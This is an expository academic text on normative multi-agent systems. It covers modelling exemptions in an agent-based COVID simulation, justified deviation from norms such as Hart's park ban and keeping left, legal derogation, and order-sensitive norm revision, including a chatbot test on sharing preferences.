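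Virginia issued nine major executive orders between March and June 2020. De Mooij and colleagues turned them into 11 simplified norms, each with a condition, a target and an effect. For example, one norm applies to primary school children (the condition), concerns going to school (the target) and cancels the trip (the effect). Other effects include wearing a mask during a visit and shortening the visit.

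Agents could not break five of the norms, such as school closures. For the other six, the chance that an agent complied depended on its trust in the government and on what it observed, such as how many people around it wore masks. The simulation lowered agents' trust after a certain point to represent fatigue.

The norms used age and health to define whom they covered, and essential work as a reason for exemption. An order to stay at home at first covered only people who were sick or at least 65, and later covered everyone. Essential workers could go to work despite the orders to stay at home and to telework. Closures of non-essential businesses did not affect places marked as essential.

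To estimate the orders' effects, de Mooij and colleagues ran the simulation with no orders, then with the first order, then with the first two, and so on.

| Orders in force | Main addition | Share of agents infected |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 48.3% |
| First | Telework encouraged, masks allowed | 34.5% |
| First two | Schools closed | 13.2% |
| First four | People who are sick or at least 65 stay at home | 9.1% |
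| First five | Everyone stays at home, non-essential businesses close | 5.7% |
| All nine | Further measures, and some relaxations | 5.2% |

Infections were about 89% lower with all nine orders than with none. Closing schools brought the largest drop, but each figure measures what an order added to those before it, so the effect would probably have looked smaller if schools had closed last.

These results do not measure the effect of any exemption, because the exemption for essential workers stayed the same throughout. To measure it, the modeller would run all nine orders with and without the exemption, changing nothing else. This would probably take more than the five runs that de Mooij and colleagues used for each policy. The averages for the first four and first five orders differ by about 4,000 infections, but the standard deviations across runs are more than 3,000.

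Such an experiment could show how many infections the exemption causes, whether they spread beyond the exempt workers, and how these results change if other people comply less. But the simulation doesn't include patients who go untreated because nurses stay at home, or shops that run out of food. If infections are the only measure, exempting nurses can only look harmful. Similarly, the village constable would look useless in a model that counted food but left out the people the constable deters from idling.

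A model fitted to real data can still get individual behaviour wrong. De Mooij and colleagues fitted theirs to reported infections and the distances that people's phones travelled. It gave people in liberal households almost no trust in the government and those in conservative households much more, contrary to the reports about masks and distancing that had led the researchers to include politics. Phone data also cannot show whether someone who left home was an essential worker or breaking the rules. A model could therefore match total travel with too many exempt workers and too few violators, or the reverse. To study an exemption, the modeller also needs data on who holds it.

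The agents cannot get an exemption by cheating. Their jobs are fixed, and their knowledge of whether they are sick comes from the disease model, so none of them falsely claims to be an essential worker or invents a symptom. If agents could lie about these things, the modeller could measure how many exploit an exemption and how that number changes when officials ask for proof. Agents would also need a reason to cheat and some chance of getting caught, and the modeller would have to estimate both from evidence about real people.

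## Cases no exception covers, and how to amend a norm

Solvers and simulations can test an exemption only in situations the modeller has included. Bench-Capon and Modgil use Hart's park to show what can go wrong in other situations. A council puts bollards across the entrances to protect people in the park from traffic. Then a visitor has a heart attack in the middle of the park, and the ambulance cannot get in.

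The bollards regiment the ban on vehicles, much as deleting transitions does in a model. The council could have proved beforehand that they would work, using a model that records where every vehicle and pedestrian is. A model checker would search all the reachable states, find none with a vehicle in the park, and correctly report that no vehicle can hit anyone there. But the states do not record anyone's health, so the proof does not show whether a sick visitor would survive. Adding health to the model would reveal the problem, but someone would first have to think of adding it.

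If the council had put up only a sign, the ambulance could have driven past it. A fine for doing so might make things worse by giving the driver a reason to stay outside. Bench-Capon and Modgil conclude that agents in unpredictable settings need to know the purpose of their norms. The ban is meant to keep people in the park safe, but obeying it here would leave one of them to die, so its purpose is a reason to break it.

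### An obstacle in the road

British drivers must keep to the left, a norm that serves both progress and safety. Yet parked cars, roadworks and cyclists make drivers cross to the right on almost every journey. Bench-Capon and Modgil use this norm to show how an agent can decide whether and how to break a norm.

Their model describes a state with four digits. The first is 0 if the road ahead is clear, 1 if it has a slow obstacle and 2 if it has a stationary one. The second is 0 if there is no oncoming car, 1 if there is one that can stop safely and 2 if there is one that cannot. The third is 0 if the driver's own car can stop safely and 1 if it cannot, and the last records any collision. The example starts in state 2100, with a stationary obstacle and an oncoming car, and both cars can stop safely.

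Each driver can continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement, which gives 5 × 5 = 25 joint actions. For the 15 in which the first driver keeps to the left, the table shows only the effect on that driver.

| First driver | Oncoming driver | Joint actions | Values demoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues or slows down | Any action | 10 | First driver's progress and safety |
| Stops | Any action | 5 | First driver's progress |
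| Changes lane | Continues or slows down | 2 | Both drivers' progress and safety |
| Changes lane | Stops | 1 | Oncoming driver's progress |
| Changes lane | Changes lane | 1 | Oncoming driver's progress and safety |
| Changes lane | Mounts the pavement | 1 | Perhaps pedestrians' safety |
| Mounts the pavement | Any action | 5 | Perhaps pedestrians' safety |

Obeying the norm always reduces the first driver's progress, so the driver has a reason to consider breaking it. But changing lanes is harmless only if the oncoming driver stops, which the first driver cannot control. Anyone who ranks safety above progress will therefore stop and wait. A reckless driver might change lanes and trust the other driver to be more careful, but two drivers who both reasoned this way would crash.

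Bench-Capon and Modgil also suggest comparing expected values. Suppose getting past without waiting is worth 1, a head-on collision is worth −1,000, and changing lane has no other possible outcomes. The driver should then change lane only if the chance that the other car stops is above 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%.

If no car is coming, changing lane gets the driver past the obstacle at no risk. Stopping would waste time, and mounting the pavement could injure a pedestrian, even if one is unlikely to be there. The driver can therefore use its values to work out that breaking the norm is better than following it, and that changing lane is the best way to break it.

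This model also has gaps, since a driver who relied on the four digits would not allow for ice or a cyclist in the other lane. The value labels show only whether an action demotes safety, not by how much, so a scratched door counts the same as a death. Bench-Capon and Modgil leave differences of degree to future work.

### Judging a departure from a norm

Agents allowed to break norms for good reasons may misjudge what their values require or excuse themselves too readily. For example, a grasshopper could argue that his songs are worth more than his share of the harvest. Designers can also build such excuses into an agent. Singh and Singh, in *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems* (2023), cite an "assertive" driving mode that Tesla announced, in which a car might roll through a stop although traffic laws generally require it to halt.

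Bench-Capon and Modgil argue that designers must give agents an acceptable ranking of values, though more than one ranking may be acceptable. For example, if an ant has promised to pay a grasshopper for singing and the harvest then fails, the ant may honourably pay and starve, or justifiably keep the food. They quote Thomas Aquinas, who held that a person in urgent need may take someone else's property, and note that this would also entitle the grasshopper to steal from the ant. A ranking that let the ant refuse to pay when it had food to spare would not be acceptable.

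This answer deals with the reckless driver, whose ranking is unacceptable, but not with a driver who puts safety first and misjudges the speed of the oncoming car. A driver who ranks safety strictly above progress might also never overtake a tractor, the problem Neufeld and colleagues found with strictly ranked norms.

When an agent has to account for departing from a norm, Singh and Singh propose that other people judge the departure by three tests adapted from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Suppose a driverless car crosses to the wrong side of the road to avoid a collision. The objective test is whether a collision was about to happen. The subjective test is whether the car acted on a belief that it was. The practical test is whether the manoeuvre was sensible in the circumstances. In heavy traffic, for example, it could risk several head-on crashes to avoid a minor one.

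An ambulance driver who removes a bollard to reach the dying visitor passes all three tests. If the call turns out to be a hoax, the driver fails the objective test but passes the subjective one, and so has an excuse rather than a justification. A driver who speeds across a crowded lawn to treat a sprained ankle fails the practical test.

Singh and Singh then use court cases to examine different reasons for breaking a norm. Protecting one's own life is among the strongest. In *Ploof v. Putnam*, a family caught in a storm tied their boat to a stranger's dock, and the owner's employee untied it. The Vermont Supreme Court held that necessity justified the mooring, so it was not trespass. But an agent has no duty to break a norm if it could not have foreseen the harm of obeying, so a park keeper who could not have known about the heart attack did nothing wrong by keeping the gate shut.

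They give personal values much less weight. In their example, *Masterpiece Cakeshop*, a baker refused on religious grounds to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. They consider the refusal unjustified because it was discriminatory. (The US Supreme Court ruled for the baker in 2018 because state officials had shown hostility to his religion. It did not rule that his values released him from the law.) Bench-Capon and Modgil leave more to the agent, who may follow any acceptable ranking.

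The reason for departing from a norm can matter more than the act. In another of Singh and Singh's examples, a volunteer overstates a poor client's income on a loan application. Singh and Singh reject this if the aim is to help the client buy an expensive house, since a large loan may not be in the client's interest. They think it could pass all three tests if the aim is to offset the bank's bias against minorities. A court might well call both fraud, so the tests depend heavily on the judgment of the person applying them.

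Singh and Singh trust court cases more than short surveys because lawyers spend days or weeks contesting each one. But courts mostly see disputed cases. Singh and Singh found no case about speeding to hospital in an emergency, which police may overlook if nobody gets hurt. A modeller who looked only at judgments could therefore miss the exceptions that people accept most readily.

### From a justified departure to a written exception

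An ambulance driver has no time to work through a table of joint actions. Bench-Capon and Modgil therefore treat exceptions as a way to store the results of earlier reasoning, as Hare recommended for norms. When someone breaks a norm for a good reason, the community records the key features of the case as an exception to use next time.

Suppose the village grain store burns down in July, and one of the seven farmers leaves the fields to rebuild it. No exemption covers her, so she violates N1. The other six harvest 12 units, enough to feed all ten villagers, but the grain would rot without a store. The villagers agree that she was right.

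To write the exception, the modeller can list the facts of the farmer's case and ask whether she would still have been justified if each had been different. Her age and the month make no difference, but it matters that the village needed the store and could spare her from the harvest. With two builders, the other five farmers would have harvested exactly ten units, and with three the village would have gone short. The village might therefore adopt this exception: "The council may release up to two farmers to rebuild the grain store." An exception for "urgent work" would be too broad, since the grasshopper might call his song urgent. One that covered only fires would not apply if a flood destroyed the store.

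Someone with authority has to adopt the exception. Until then, the next builder will also violate N1 and have to justify it afterwards. Bench-Capon and Modgil point out that patterns found by data mining get their authority from the number of cases that support them, whereas in law a single decision by the right court can create an exception.

Amending a regimented norm requires changing what its enforcement mechanism allows, as well as its wording. If a council uses bollards to enforce a ban on vehicles and then exempts ambulances, it must also give the crews a key to the bollards.

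### Narrowing a norm without repealing it

Stolpe's *Norm-system revision* (2010) uses the legal term "derogation" for limiting a norm's scope by registering exceptions to it. Governatori and Rotolo's *Changing Legal Systems* (2008) contrasts derogation with two ways to remove a norm. The table applies all three changes to N1 in the winter after the grasshopper's idle summer.

| Change | What happens to N1 | The grasshopper's violation |
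|---|---|---|
| Derogation, to exempt builders | It stays in force with a new exception | Stands |
| Abrogation | It ends from now on | Usually stands |
| Annulment | The village treats it as never having been valid | Disappears |

If N1 is abrogated, N2 still forbids the farmers to feed the grasshopper, because he broke N1 while it was in force. If N1 is annulled, he has broken no norm, so the farmers may feed him.

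Governatori and Rotolo also show why a modeller should change the rules and not just the list of conclusions. Suppose a rule taxes people with high incomes at the top rate, and the program has concluded that Nino has a high income and owes that rate. If the modeller deletes "high income" from the conclusions and a program rebuilds the rules from the rest, the new rule taxes everyone at the top rate. Adding a defeater to the existing rules avoids this. They found that adding rules did not fully capture abrogation or annulment, but it suits derogation well because an exception is itself an added rule.

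Stolpe formalizes derogation in input/output logic, with an example based on Norwegian data protection law. The code contains a general ban on processing personal data, (⊤, ¬process), and a permission to process data with consent, (consent, process). The general ban also applies when there is consent, so the code implies (consent, ¬process), which contradicts the permission. Derogation removes this implied ban, and must also remove the general ban, which would otherwise imply it again. The ban on processing without consent, (¬consent, ¬process), remains.

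A program that stored only the remaining norms would find no ban when it had no information about whether someone had consented. On Stolpe's account, the general ban therefore applies by default, and the set of norms shrinks only when an exceptional case arises.

The version of derogation Stolpe uses for illustration can remove too much. If the village also required people to keep their promises, exempting the sick from work in this way would release them from their promises too. Stolpe acknowledges that the operation is very strong and says it can be repaired without changing the definition of exemption.

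To amend the norm so that sick villagers must rest instead of work, the village first derogates from N1 and then adds N3, which requires them to rest. If it only wants to exempt the sick from work, it stops after the derogation.

Some permissions protect people from norms that do not exist yet. A constitutional right, for example, usually overrides no current ban but blocks future ones. Stolpe proves that an act has this protection exactly when adding a ban on it to the code would make the act an exemption. If the village guarantees that carers may stay with the child, a later order for everyone to join the harvest will not bind the carers.

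### When the order of statements matters

People often change their norms in conversation without saying which earlier statement they are amending. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, propose inference rules for this situation. Their program keeps every statement with its date and works out what the speaker now wants. They prefer this to rewriting the norms after each change, because a long chain of edits is hard to track.

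Their later version, in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, lets the designer choose whether acts that nobody has mentioned are allowed or forbidden. If they are forbidden, an act becomes permissible when a permission covers it and no ban defeats that permission. A ban that applies in the circumstances defeats the permission in either of two cases:

- The speaker stated the ban later, and it covers everything that the permission covers.
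- The ban covers the act in question, but not everything that the permission covers.

Suppose the council announces on Monday that no vehicles may enter the park, and on Friday that ambulances may. When an ambulance arrives on Saturday, the permission covers it. The first case does not apply because, although the ban covers every ambulance, the council stated it before the permission. The second case does not apply either, because the ban covers everything that the permission covers. The ambulance may therefore enter, but a delivery van has no permission and must stay out.

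If the council had made the same announcements in the opposite order, the first case would apply and the ambulance would have to stay out. For other pairs of norms, the order makes no difference.

| Permission | Ban | If the ban came first | If the permission came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulances may enter | No vehicles may enter | Ambulances may enter | Ambulances may not enter |
| Vehicles may enter | No lorries may enter | Lorries may not enter | Lorries may not enter |
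| Ambulances may enter | Nobody may drive on the grass | Ambulances must keep off the grass | Ambulances must keep off the grass |

Order matters when the ban is at least as broad as the permission. In the last row, neither norm covers the other, so the ban prevails where they overlap. If the visitor collapsed on the lawn, the ambulance is not allowed to reach them unless the council says, after announcing both bans, that ambulances may drive on the grass.

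The first row conflicts with the traditional preference for the specific rule, which Olson and colleagues call a red herring. They argue that when the specific norm seems to win regardless of order, the two norms do not conflict. For example, someone who must cook but may not cook vegetables can obey both by cooking something else. On Stolpe's account, the ambulances' permission would survive the later ban, so a council that repeats a general ban should say whether the old exceptions still hold.

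The modeller needs the 2024 version for N1 because it can limit a duty. Suppose a village requires everyone to work, then later makes work optional for the sick. Both norms concern the same act, so the later one prevails wherever its condition holds, and only the healthy still have to work. The 2026 version uses norms only to stop an agent from doing something forbidden, so it treats a duty to work as permission to work and cannot express an exemption from that duty.

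Olson and colleagues tested the 2026 version in a chatbot that shares people's preferences only as those people allow. In one test, Plato forbids it to share his preferences about drinks with Socrates, then allows it to share his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the correct answer is "I can't say", because the two norms overlap and the ban prevails. The chatbot answered correctly in all 1,536 artificial dialogues. Olson and colleagues supplied the correct answers themselves, so the test shows that the program follows the rules, but not that the rules match what people would mean. They also consider only one speaker's norms at a time. To give King Rex's permission priority over his minister's later ban, the modeller would have to add a rule about authority.

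### When exceptions empty a norm

Exceptions to the park ban can add up, just as exemptions from N1 do. Suppose the ban keeps out 100 vehicles a week, and each new exception admits a fifth of the vehicles still banned. The first exception admits 20 vehicles, but the tenth admits fewer than three, so hardly anyone objects to it. After ten exceptions, the ban keeps out only about 11 of the original 100.

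As with the Fourth Amendment, the modeller should count how many cases the norm still decides, then compare the result with the norm's purpose. The park has no exact limit like the harvest's, but the ban has failed if children can no longer play there safely, even if every driver obeys it.

A broad final exception is another warning sign. The Norwegian law that Stolpe quotes allows the processing of personal data with consent or under a statute, and then lists six further grounds. The last is any justifiable interest that the person's right to privacy does not outweigh. In cases that reach this ground, someone has to weigh privacy against the other interest, much as they would without a ban on processing. The ban still has some effect if whoever processes the data must show that a ground applies.

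Several exceptions sometimes share a reason, as when a council exempts ambulances, then fire engines, then police cars. A single exception for emergency vehicles is shorter and also covers a mountain rescue team's vehicles, which nobody thought of. The norm that lets villagers choose between farming and approved play similarly covers bards without naming them.

Frequent breaches that everyone accepts also suggest that a norm is worded wrongly. If drivers must cross to the right on almost every journey, "keep left" does not describe what people expect of them. "Keep left unless you need to pass an obstacle and the other lane is clear" is closer, and an agent that followed it would not have to justify passing each parked car.

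For the park, the council might replace the ban and its ten exceptions with a permit system and a walking-pace speed limit. Rewriting a norm can accidentally drop an exception, for instance if an ambulance from another town has no permit. Before adopting the new version, the council should check that it gives the right result in every case that led to an exception.
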